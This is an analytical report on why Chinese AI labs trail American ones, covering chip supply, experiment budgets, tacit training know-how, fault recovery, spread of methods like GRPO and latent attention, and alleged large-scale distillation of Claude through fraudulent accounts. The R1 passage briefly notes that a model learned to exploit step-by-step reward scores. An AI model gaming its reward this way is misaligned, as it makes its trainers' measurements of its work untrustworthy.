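| Some of Huawei's own language models | Several thousand Huawei Ascends | Training |
| A version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (2026) | Huawei Ascends | Training, but it is unclear which stages |

GLM-5.2 matters most because CAISI put it only about six months behind the American frontier. If Z.ai trained a version of that quality entirely on Ascends, a Chinese lab no longer needs Nvidia chips to get that close. The result would mean much less if Z.ai developed the training method on Nvidia chips and then repeated it on Ascends, or moved only the later stages of training to Ascends.

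Most labs have first used Chinese chips for work other than large training runs. ByteDance and Tencent planned to serve users with Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to move serving, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to Huawei's new system before they risk a major pre-training run on it. Moving this work still helps research because it frees Nvidia chips for experiments.

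### Money

Many Chinese labs would have fewer chips than American labs even without export controls. The comparison between Anthropic and two Chinese start-ups is of spending, and the start-ups could not have spent as much as Anthropic even if Nvidia had been free to sell them any chip. Chan attributes their shortage to limited capital as well as the controls.

The licence applications suggest that the biggest Chinese companies, by contrast, wanted and could pay for many more chips than they were able to get. At an assumed $20,000 each, the 3.4 million chips in the applications would cost $68 billion, more than Alibaba's three-year investment plan. Some of the applications may never have led to orders.

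### What compute does before the final run

Experiments take up most of a lab's compute, so their size matters. Alibaba's Qwen team tested ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it didn't have enough compute to run every experiment at 7 billion, according to its technical lead, Lin Junyang, in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). If the amount of data grows in proportion to the parameters, an experiment at 7 billion takes (7 / 1.8)² ≈ 15 times as much compute.

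Small trials can be misleading about how a design will perform at scale. Suppose a new design brings no benefit at 10²¹ FLOP, but its efficiency improves by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute. The gain would be 21% in a trial at 10²³ FLOP and 46% in a final run at 10²⁵. A lab that could test only at 10²¹ would drop the idea. It might also adopt a design that helps only small models, and discover the mistake only after the final run. Epoch AI gives the Transformer, the network design behind almost all language models, as a real example of a design whose gains grow with scale.

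The number of trials a lab can afford depends on its compute for the year (B), the share it uses to serve customers (s) and the size of its final run (F). If every trial is 1% as large as the final run, the number is

n = ((1 − s) × B − F) / (0.01 × F)

Take a rich lab with 10²⁷ FLOP a year and a poor lab with 10²⁶.

| Size of final run | Share used for serving | Trials, rich lab | Trials, poor lab | Ratio |
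|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | None | 9,900 | 900 | 11 |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | None | 1,900 | 100 | 19 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 50% at the rich lab, 80% at the poor lab | 4,900 | 100 | 49 |

The final training run takes the same amount of compute at both labs, so it uses a much larger share of the smaller lab's total. A tenfold difference in compute can therefore become a nearly fiftyfold difference in the number of experiments. The smaller lab could make its experiments ten times smaller and run 1,000 of them, but it would learn less from each about what works at full size.

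A lab that runs 49 times as many trials won't make 49 times as many discoveries, because researchers test their most promising ideas first and some trials will only confirm what a rival has already published. But labs that can copy others' work still need experiments. Even MiniMax and Z.ai, which can read other labs' reports, spend heavily on them.

### What Chinese lab leaders said at AGI-Next

At AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Lin said that American compute may exceed "ours by one to two orders of magnitude", or 10 to 100 times. Lin added that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into research for the next generation of models, whereas work for customers took up the vast majority of Alibaba's. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI in three to five years at 20%, and called that very optimistic.

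Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned that the gap might be widening, because American companies keep most of their models closed and Chinese successes with open models can give a false impression. Yao Shunyu, by then at Tencent, rated China's chances as quite high. Yao named chip production and software as the main bottlenecks but thought a shortage of people willing to take big risks mattered more. eWeek reported that the researchers put the chance of a Chinese lead below 20%, but only Lin gave that figure.

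The speakers had reasons to stress a lack of compute. Blaming compute for being behind is more comfortable than blaming a lack of skill, and it supports requests for money. According to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), Tang's company had co-hosted the summit and had just listed its shares in Hong Kong. Tang suggested that the government could help researchers find more time for innovation, and the moderator ended by calling for more capital and chips. Lin may have wanted Alibaba to give the Qwen team more of its compute.

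But Tang's new shareholders were unlikely to welcome the news that rivals were pulling away. Lin's lower figure is also consistent with estimates by outsiders who had nothing to gain from it. RAND's national ratio is below ten, so the upper figure is believable only for a comparison between the richest American labs and a small Chinese one. Alibaba's lack of chips for research is also partly its own decision, because it could give up some revenue by serving fewer customers and use the chips to run more experiments.

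### Whether scarcity makes labs efficient

Lin also argued that a shortage can help, because rich labs "waste GPUs" on models that turn out to be useless and have little reason to design their models and computer systems together. Chinese labs have found many ways to save compute. Chan lists sparse attention, in which the model fully processes only some of the earlier text, and formats that store each number in 4 bits. Yang Zhilin said at the summit that Moonshot's optimizer had doubled what K2 learned from each token.

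These savings can close the gap only if they help Chinese labs more than American ones. If a Chinese lab with 10²⁶ FLOP finds and publishes a method that doubles its compute efficiency, its effective compute rises to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An American lab with 10²⁷ FLOP can adopt the same method and get 2 × 10²⁷, so it still has ten times as much. Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, even when a lab also copies its rivals' methods and trains on their models' answers.

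R1 is the best example of a lab succeeding with less compute, since DeepSeek used perhaps a tenth of o1's training compute. But OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked, so DeepSeek didn't have to run all the experiments that led to that discovery.

Sources also disagree on whether scarcity makes labs bolder. Epoch AI suggests that it does, because a small lab loses less from a failed run than a large one does. Yao observed the opposite in China, where researchers prefer problems that someone else has shown to be solvable. Some of this caution may come from having fewer trials. Suppose the two labs in the last row of the table each give a fifth of their trials to ideas with a 1% chance of success. The poor lab tests 20 such ideas and has an 18% chance that at least one works. The rich lab tests 980 and is almost certain to find one that works. A Chinese lab may therefore be right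 to choose safer problems, even if its researchers are just as original as their American rivals.

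## What is learned only by running large training jobs

If much of the practical know-how for training large models is unwritten and takes years to learn, Chinese labs could trail for lack of it even with enough chips. Researchers have studied the same problem in lasers, nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft.

### Skill that written instructions leave out

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed the spread of a new gas laser from the Canadian defence laboratory that announced it in 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The device was small and cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could make another in a few days. Yet Collins met nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone. The laboratories that had one had all learned from others, through visits, phone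 calls or transfers of staff.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that people who built a laser from a circuit diagram naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory could see that the capacitor belonged on a frame close to the electrode. Builders also took trouble over details that didn't matter. One laboratory gave up on machining its electrodes to the fine tolerances it thought necessary, while an American one used pieces of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

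The experts had often not noticed which details mattered, so they could not have written them down. They also kept some things to themselves. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that the information in a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) applies the idea of tacit knowledge to the bomb. It defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can, in a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. The paper argues that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because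 designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

An American experiment suggests the opposite. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, though they never had to build it. People seem able to learn principles and designs from documents, and the difficulties start when they have to make a design work.

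Andrea and Mauro Gilli applied the argument to China in *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018). They hold that modern weapons have become so complex that a latecomer gains little from copying. In Gady's interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (2019), they explain that stolen designs omit production methods and that an impurity in a turbine blade can ruin an aircraft. China had worked on one type of jet engine since the 1980s and invested more than $20 billion in a decade, but its best engines still exploded in ground tests and its engineers could not work out why.

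In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), Robert Farley replied that the Gillis' argument explains stealth aircraft better than it explains most weapons. The spread of cruise missiles, for example, depends mainly on which countries decide to build them. Farley added that the Gillis had left out export controls and other legal barriers, which also slow imitators. The same objection applies to AI, because chip controls also slow Chinese labs.

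Farley also pointed out that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. The Gillis answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that second place is worth little when a few loose fasteners can make an aircraft visible to radar. By contrast, a language model that is slightly worse than the best is still useful for most work. The engine problem also seems to have been temporary. National Security Journal reports that Chinese stealth fighters built since 2023 have a domestic engine, the WS-15, which would mean that China needed about four decades to learn to make one.

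Know-how about training large models should spread faster than know-how about making turbine blades. Engineers can tell within days or weeks that a training run has failed, and they can copy software exactly, which they cannot do with a blade. But some of the skill in a training run depends on the particular data, network and chips, so an exact copy of another team's code may still not work well.

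### Where experience enters a training run

Labs reveal little about their data mixtures. *DeepSeek-V4* lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents but not their shares. Moonshot published its methods for collecting Kimi K3's data but not the data itself, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Labs do share some general lessons. For an earlier Kimi model, *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that mixing in images early and in a low proportion works better than adding them late, as was usual. Another lab would still need its own trials to find the right proportion for its text and images.

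Predicting a large run from small ones depends on settings that change with size. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the parameters. DeepSeek used a peak rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, and 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ for V4-Pro, which took 3.9 times as much training compute. An outsider can fit a simple rule to these two points:

2.0 / 2.7 = 3.9^k, so k ≈ −0.22

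For a run ten times the size of V4-Pro's, the rule gives 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ × 10^(−0.22) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. But two points aren't enough to tell whether the rule holds at that size, or whether either of DeepSeek's values was the best. DeepSeek's account of its settings doesn't include the trials that would show this.

DeepSeek published the two remedies that stopped V4's loss spikes, but not all of their settings. Its report gives exact limits for the first, a cap on extreme values. The second, which chooses experts with an older copy of the parameters, slows training by about 20% while it is on. DeepSeek doesn't say how old the copy should be, how big a spike should turn the remedy on, or how long it should stay on. Another lab would have to find these settings by trial, on a run large enough to have such spikes.

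Some instabilities have a mathematical fix, which is much easier to pass on. V4 has wider connections between its layers than older networks, and an earlier version of this design often became unstable in networks with many layers. If every layer strengthened a signal by 10%, V4-Pro's 61 layers would multiply it by 1.1⁶¹ ≈ 335. DeepSeek therefore requires the matrix that mixes the signals to have non-negative entries, with every row and column adding up to 1. This prevents the mixing from enlarging a signal, and any lab can apply the same constraint without having seen the instability itself.

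Moonshot's fix for instability has already spread. Its optimizer MuonClip, a version of the older Muon, monitors the attention scores, which determine how much weight the model gives each earlier token, and shrinks the relevant parameters when the highest score passes a limit. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another large model, describes the same method with a limit of 100 for the main part of pre-training and 200 for long texts. The engineers still had to find an efficient way to get the highest score, because the fast software that calculates attention never stores the full table of scores.

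MuonClip doesn't work everywhere, however. *Musec* (2026) tested it on three small networks. At the highest learning rate, it failed on two and did much worse on the third than it had at lower rates. Moonshot's spike-free run therefore depended on well-chosen settings as well as on the optimizer.

It also depended on some luck. *Dion3* (2026) explains that the standard training software of the time stored parameters in a way that happened to suit Muon, and that later releases dropped it. Moonshot's network also consisted mostly of small matrices, and the lab's way of dividing the work spread Muon's calculations across chips with little communication. As with the laser's wire, someone who copied the optimizer into a different network, with newer software, might find it much slower and not know why.

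Low-precision arithmetic, which stores numbers in fewer bits, saves time and memory but causes rounding errors, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. *StoSignSGD* (2026) reports that pre-training very small models with Muon in an extreme 4-bit format broke down within about a hundred steps at every size. DeepSeek used 4-bit numbers more cautiously in V4. It introduced them in post-training, for the experts' parameters and for one step in the search through earlier text, while the optimizer kept a 32-bit copy of the parameters.

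DeepSeek's V3 report (2024) describes a less obvious problem. When Nvidia's chips added up products of 8-bit numbers, they kept only about 14 bits of the total, so the engineers moved the running totals to more precise circuits at short intervals. Anyone who reads the report can now avoid this problem, but a lab with a new network or a new chip has to discover for itself which calculations will tolerate low-precision numbers.

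Chinese labs, at least, have documented well how to divide the work among chips. The Muon optimizer needs whole matrices, but the usual way of saving memory splits them across chips. DeepSeek used a packing algorithm to give each chip a few complete matrices, which typically wasted less than 10% of the memory. Its engineers also made the chips add numbers in a fixed order. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. With a fixed order, engineers can repeat a calculation exactly and trace a loss spike to its cause. The published methods fit DeepSeek's own network and cluster, so other labs have to adapt them.

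Reinforcement learning for agents requires environments that survive interruptions. DeepSeek's system can provide anything from a single function call to a complete virtual computer, and it records every command with its result. When a job restarts, the system returns the recorded results instead of running the commands again. Otherwise a command that adds a line to a file would add it twice, and the model would learn from a situation it had not created. Moonshot has gone further and released AgentENV, its environment software. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on Moonshot's report, also covers how the lab generates tasks. The tasks and their scoring rules are just as important, but labs mostly keep them private.

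### What faults cost at different sizes

Recovery from faults is the easiest of these skills to put a number on. In its Llama 3 report (2024), Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips:

54 × 24 / 419 ≈ 3.1 hours between faults

If a cluster of 16,384 chips has a fault about every 3.1 hours, a cluster of 100,000 chips will have one about every half hour (3.1 × 16,384 / 100,000 ≈ 0.5), assuming each chip causes faults at the same rate.

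Labs protect themselves by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the whole state of training. After a fault, the chips load the latest checkpoint and repeat whatever they had done since. A fault comes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so

share of time lost ≈ (half the checkpoint interval + restart time) / time between faults

The table compares a slow team, which saves every 10 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart, with a fast team, which saves every 2 minutes and takes 2 minutes to restart.

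| Chips | Time between faults | Lost by the slow team | Lost by the fast team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 25 hours | 1% | 0.2% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 8% | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 50% | 10% |

The team that recovers slowly from failures would hardly notice its losses on 2,048 chips and would have little reason to build anything better. On 100,000 chips it would waste half the cluster, and the team that recovers quickly would get 1.8 times as much work out of the same hardware. Engineers could predict this on paper, but they need that many chips to test a new recovery system at full scale.

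Saving more often has a cost too. If every save stops training for time c, the interval that wastes the least time is

√(2 × c × time between faults)

With a six-second pause and a fault every 30 minutes, this gives √(2 × 0.1 × 30) ≈ 2.4 minutes. The formula is simple, but making the pause and the restart so short takes practical skill. After a fault, the system has to find the faulty part among 100,000 chips, replace it and reload the model across the cluster. At four bytes each, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 6.4 terabytes, not counting the optimizer's state.

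The fault rate at 100,000 chips is extrapolated from one 2024 cluster, and newer hardware may be more reliable. Meta's engineers had also automated most of the recovery work by then. They had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, so much of what they had learned about recovery was already in software.

### What Chinese labs have shown they can do

ByteDance's MegaScale paper (2024) is good evidence that Chinese engineers can run large clusters well. ByteDance's engineers trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 chips at 55% of the theoretical maximum speed, compared with the usual 30–50%. In another run, which lasted several weeks on more than 10,000 chips, their system recovered from faults over 100 times. That number is believable because, at Llama 3's fault rate, 10,000 chips would have about 100 faults in three weeks.

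DeepSeek's progress from V3 to V4 shows a different skill, changing many things at once and still completing the training. V4 has a new optimizer, wider connections between layers and a new way of compressing earlier text. The engineers introduced some of these changes in stages. They started with texts of 4,000 tokens and gradually extended them to a million, and they trained V4-Flash on a trillion tokens with ordinary attention before switching to sparse attention. The loss spikes show that changing so much was risky, but both V4 models came out well.

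Moonshot has also moved to larger runs. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* puts K3 at 104.2 billion active parameters, more than three times as many as K2. If Moonshot used the same number of tokens for both, K3's training compute was

6 × (104.2 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which happens to equal V4-Pro's. The true figure is higher if, as seems likely, Moonshot used more tokens.

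Labs write these reports about themselves and prefer to describe successes. Outsiders can download K2 and test it, but they can't check that its training had no spikes. DeepSeek's account of its instabilities is easier to believe because it is unflattering. Other developers' use of Moonshot's method is independent evidence that it works. Chan told Congress that American AI researchers recognise the innovations in Chinese papers as genuine, and that copying American models' outputs can't fully explain Chinese progress.

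Together, the reports are convincing evidence that Chinese engineers know how to manage runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP and clusters of a little over 10,000 chips. They contain no comparable evidence for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or clusters of 100,000 chips, which American labs already have experience with. Chinese engineers may be able to manage runs at that scale too, but they can't demonstrate it without the chips.

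A change to Huawei's chips would make part of their experience out of date. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a team fine-tuned V4-Flash on 128 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and completed all 800 steps without a numerical failure. The run covered at most

800 × 128 × 8,192 ≈ 840 million tokens

or about one part in 38,000 of V4-Flash's pre-training. At Llama 3's fault rate, 128 chips would also run for more than two weeks between faults. The test shows that the software works, but it says almost nothing about how Huawei's chips would behave in a large pre-training run.

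Some Chinese labs may not need this experience. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports claims by people in the industry that other labs build on DeepSeek's published base models, and that waiting for the next release can produce better results than months of a lab's own experiments. The newsletter couldn't verify these claims. It also cites Nvidia's description of Kimi K2.5, according to which Moonshot continued pre-training on about 15 trillion tokens, a very large job in itself. But if some labs do wait, they also stop practising. The Gillis told Gady that experience in weapons production is lost quickly when nobody uses it, and the same could happen to a pre-training team.

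### How long the experience stays scarce

How to build the laser did not stay secret for long. When Collins wrote in 1974, a recent article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, though an American laboratory that tried to follow it still telephoned its authors first. Companies had also begun to sell finished lasers, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own, so its staff no longer needed to know how.

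Training software now does something similar. Along with K3, Moonshot released the tools it uses to spread experts over chips and to speed up attention. Training recipes are also becoming more alike. K3's post-training, like that of DeepSeek's V4 three months earlier, combined specialist models into one and prepared it for 4-bit numbers. Moonshot may have copied DeepSeek or reached the method independently, but either way more than one team now knows how to use it.

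The newest open models suggest that knowledge of how to train at this level has spread quite widely. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* uses only 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters for each token. When it came out in November 2026, it ranked first or second among open-weight models on most tests of agents and coding, and it beat one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a test of software tool use. It was still well behind on expert scientific reasoning.

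In a company discussion in April 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alex Paino said that five to ten people could probably retrain GPT-4, which had come out two years earlier. His colleague Daniel Selsam added that knowing someone else has done something makes it much easier to do. Paino was talking about OpenAI's own staff, using the company's chips and software that contained years of corrections, so his estimate doesn't mean that any ten good engineers could do it. It does suggest that within two years most of what a lab learns from a frontier run ends up in its tools, where newcomers can use it without having gone through the original failures.

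If Chinese labs turn experience into tools about as fast as US labs do, a lack of know-how from older runs can't hold them back for long. But experience from the largest recent runs remains scarce, and labs with more chips will keep gaining it first.

AI-written code probably shortens the delay. Neurohive reports that Kimi K3 designed a prototype chip for running language models in 48 hours without human help and checked it with open-source tools. This would normally take a team of engineers months. The chip existed only in simulation, but a model that can design it can presumably also write much of the software for dividing a training job or restarting it after a fault. Because K3's weights are public, small labs in any country can use it for this.

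This help is most valuable where a test can quickly show whether the code is right. An AI model can measure within minutes whether a new program for multiplying matrices is faster and gives the correct result. It can't learn as cheaply whether a data mixture will work well in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, or whether a network will become unstable after ten trillion tokens, because a lab must first pay for the run. That lab then gets the records from which its engineers and AI models can learn.

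## How methods pass from one lab to another

A lab can learn from a rival without repeating all of its experiments. It can read the rival's papers, download its models, hire its staff, rebuild a method after hearing that it works, or train its own models on answers from the rival's models. Chinese labs publish much more than American ones, so American researchers can learn most Chinese methods by reading, while Chinese researchers have to get recent American methods in slower or more disputed ways.

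### Papers and open weights

When a lab publishes a method, all other labs can read about it within a day, but they usually don't learn about the failed trials behind it. DeepSeek's two best-known techniques spread through publication.

One is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in May 2024 to save memory. As a language model writes, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. DeepSeek trained its models to store one short compressed list and recover the keys and values from it. V3 has 128 attention heads in each layer, which work in parallel, and each head uses keys and values of 128 numbers. Without compression, every token would take up

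128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per layer

The compressed list has 576 numbers, 57 times fewer than the uncompressed one. But many labs already saved memory by letting several attention heads share keys and values, an idea from Google. With eight shared sets, that method stores 2,048 numbers, so the compressed list was about 3.6 times smaller than a typical rival's.

The other technique, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), dates from February 2024 and makes reinforcement learning cheaper. Training has to reward answers that are better than expected, which requires some estimate of what to expect. In the usual method, which OpenAI published in 2017, a second model learns to predict the score. With GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the group's average serves as the estimate:

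advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers to a question are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes the right answers more likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. A programmer can implement the formula in an afternoon, but finding enough questions of suitable difficulty takes many trials, and the paper can't supply such questions for a different model.

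Other labs have adopted both latent attention and GRPO. Moonshot used latent attention in Kimi K2, and the French company Mistral used it in Mistral Large 3. In 2025, Nvidia, Microsoft, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit lab, trained reasoning models with GRPO or variants of it. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 also uses corrections to GRPO from ByteDance and from researchers in Singapore.

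This is better evidence of scientific capability than a count of papers or citations, because each of these labs risked its own compute on the idea. But both techniques made an existing process more efficient rather than opening a new direction, as the Transformer and reasoning models did. Chinese techniques also often build on American ones. For example, Moonshot's optimizer is a version of Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024.

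Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google knows whether those labs use latent attention or GRPO, so the list of adopters is probably too short. Epoch AI points out that the big labs still follow the academic literature and can copy open models as easily as anyone. DeepSeek has no such access to the design of GPT-5.5. The Chinese labs benefit from openness mostly by learning from one another, since they don't all have to pay for the same experiments. R1's success also drew other companies toward open models. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

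Open weights give a lab more than a paper does, because the lab can continue training the released model. But it is easy to overstate how much Chinese labs depend on this. People in the industry told AI Proem that Kimi K2.5 was "built on" DeepSeek's V3 and GLM-5 on V3.2, but for Kimi this can be true only of the design. Moonshot made K2.5 from K2, which it pre-trained itself and which has about a trillion parameters, compared with V3's 671 billion.

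### Hiring, conversation and data sellers

Recruits often know which ideas failed at their last lab, and papers rarely report these failures. Chinese labs gain such knowledge from researchers returning from abroad, but poorer institutions also lose people to richer ones, especially when researchers leave universities with few chips for companies with many. Informal talk probably favours American labs, because many of them are close together in the San Francisco Bay Area.

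Training data may also pass through the firms that sell it. According to AI Proem's unverified accounts, an American lab might pay about $10 million for a set of expert-labelled examples that the seller agrees not to resell for a month or two. Chinese labs such as Z.ai and MiniMax then allegedly buy part of the set for $1–2 million. If this is common, some of the capability lag is the time spent waiting for the resale restriction to end and then training on the data. The buyers would also learn which tasks the American lab thought worth paying for, but they would still need the reinforcement learning systems and tests to use the examples.

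### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models are the best-documented case of labs rebuilding a method its inventor kept secret. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and other labs released their own reasoning models within months.

| Model | Lab | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
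| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

Release dates can be a misleading measure of how quickly labs reproduced the method behind OpenAI's o1. By that measure, the Chinese labs were at least as quick as Google and Anthropic, but Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If so, Anthropic waited five months to release a model. OpenAI had also probably finished o1 some time before announcing it in September.

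OpenAI disclosed that it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason step by step. Its charts showed accuracy rising with more training and with more computation per answer. It published a few complete examples of o1's reasoning but hid the rest from users, and it did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems or the scoring method.

DeepSeek already had GRPO and a strong base model, V3, but it still had to find out what to reward. Many researchers guessed that o1 depended on scoring each step of the reasoning, or on searching through possible next steps as chess programs do. DeepSeek tried both without success and explained why in its R1 report (2025). The model could learn to exploit the step scores, and there were too many possible continuations to search. DeepSeek then had success with a simpler method, which checked only the final answer and the format. In an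 experiment called R1-Zero, this alone raised V3's score on AIME, a mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 71.0%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 the engineers added a few thousand readable examples and further rounds of training.

DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and the full version of OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%, though o1 scored higher on graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek had learned from OpenAI's announcement that the effort would be worthwhile, but had learned little about how to succeed.

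Epoch AI calls this a "four-minute mile" effect and gives a second example. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, astonished biologists before its methods were public. A small academic team that knew only the outline built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. Epoch AI estimates that the team used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Both cases suggest that a capable team can rebuild most of a method in a few months.

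DeepSeek may have had more help than this account suggests. Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's models in 2024, according to Just Security, an online journal. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled them. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers but that the web pages it had collected contained some. Those answers may well have improved V3, but they don't explain R1-Zero well, because o1 hid its reasoning and other teams soon got similar gains from different base models with the published recipe.

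### What a model's answers pass on

Strictly, distillation means training a smaller model to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next token. Outsiders can't see those probabilities in a closed model, so they train on its written answers, which most people also call distillation. The practice is common and often legitimate. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Google distils its fast Gemini Flash models from larger ones, and that academics distil other companies' models for research.

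DeepSeek's experiments are the best public evidence of how much distillation can do. The lab trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's answers. At roughly 5,000 tokens each, that is only 4 billion tokens. The scores below come from Epoch AI. The compute column compares each model's pre-training compute with the estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1. Pre-training compute is calculated with the 6 × N × D rule, using the 18 trillion tokens on which Alibaba pre-trained Qwen2.5.

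| Model | Active parameters | Compute relative to R1 | AIME | MATH | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 100% | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 86% | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 38% | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 19% | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4% | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

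Distillation seems to pass on problem-solving methods much better than knowledge. With a fifth of R1's compute, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 95% as high as R1 on MATH, a set of contest problems, but only 69% as high on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The smallest model did little better on GPQA than the 25% it could get by guessing. The two smallest models also had an advantage in mathematics, because DeepSeek started from versions that Alibaba had already trained further on that subject.

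DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, without using R1's answers. It scored 47.0% on AIME, while the model of the same size distilled from R1 scored 72.6%. Distillation worked better and took less compute, but it requires a strong model that someone has already trained. A lab that wants to surpass that model has to do its own reinforcement learning.

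### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It linked the accounts to the labs through internet addresses and other technical records, and in some cases other companies had observed the same activity. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Mahmood's congressional testimony, OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and others that month in a memo to a House committee.

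Anthropic's longer September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), accused seven Chinese labs and gave much larger numbers. The last column below is based on Nathan Lambert's guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange, which Epoch AI also uses.

| Lab | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
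| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million | 130 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 4 billion |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.5 trillion |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 230 billion |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 121 billion |

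Most of these totals are far larger than the 4 billion tokens DeepSeek needed to distil R1. Some labs also used Claude to grade answers or write code for their own research, so not every exchange produced an example to imitate.

None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusation. TechRadar reports that China's embassy in Washington denied the wider American charges and said that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously. In June, after Anthropic accused Alibaba, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of research at SenseTime's institute, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Tian called distillation a standard industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime was one of the seven labs in the September report.

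Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusations and uses them to argue for tighter chip controls. Outsiders can't check its records. Still, the detail of the accusations and the number of separate accusers make it likely that large-scale distillation took place. Anthropic can't tell from its own traffic how much distillation contributed to the models.

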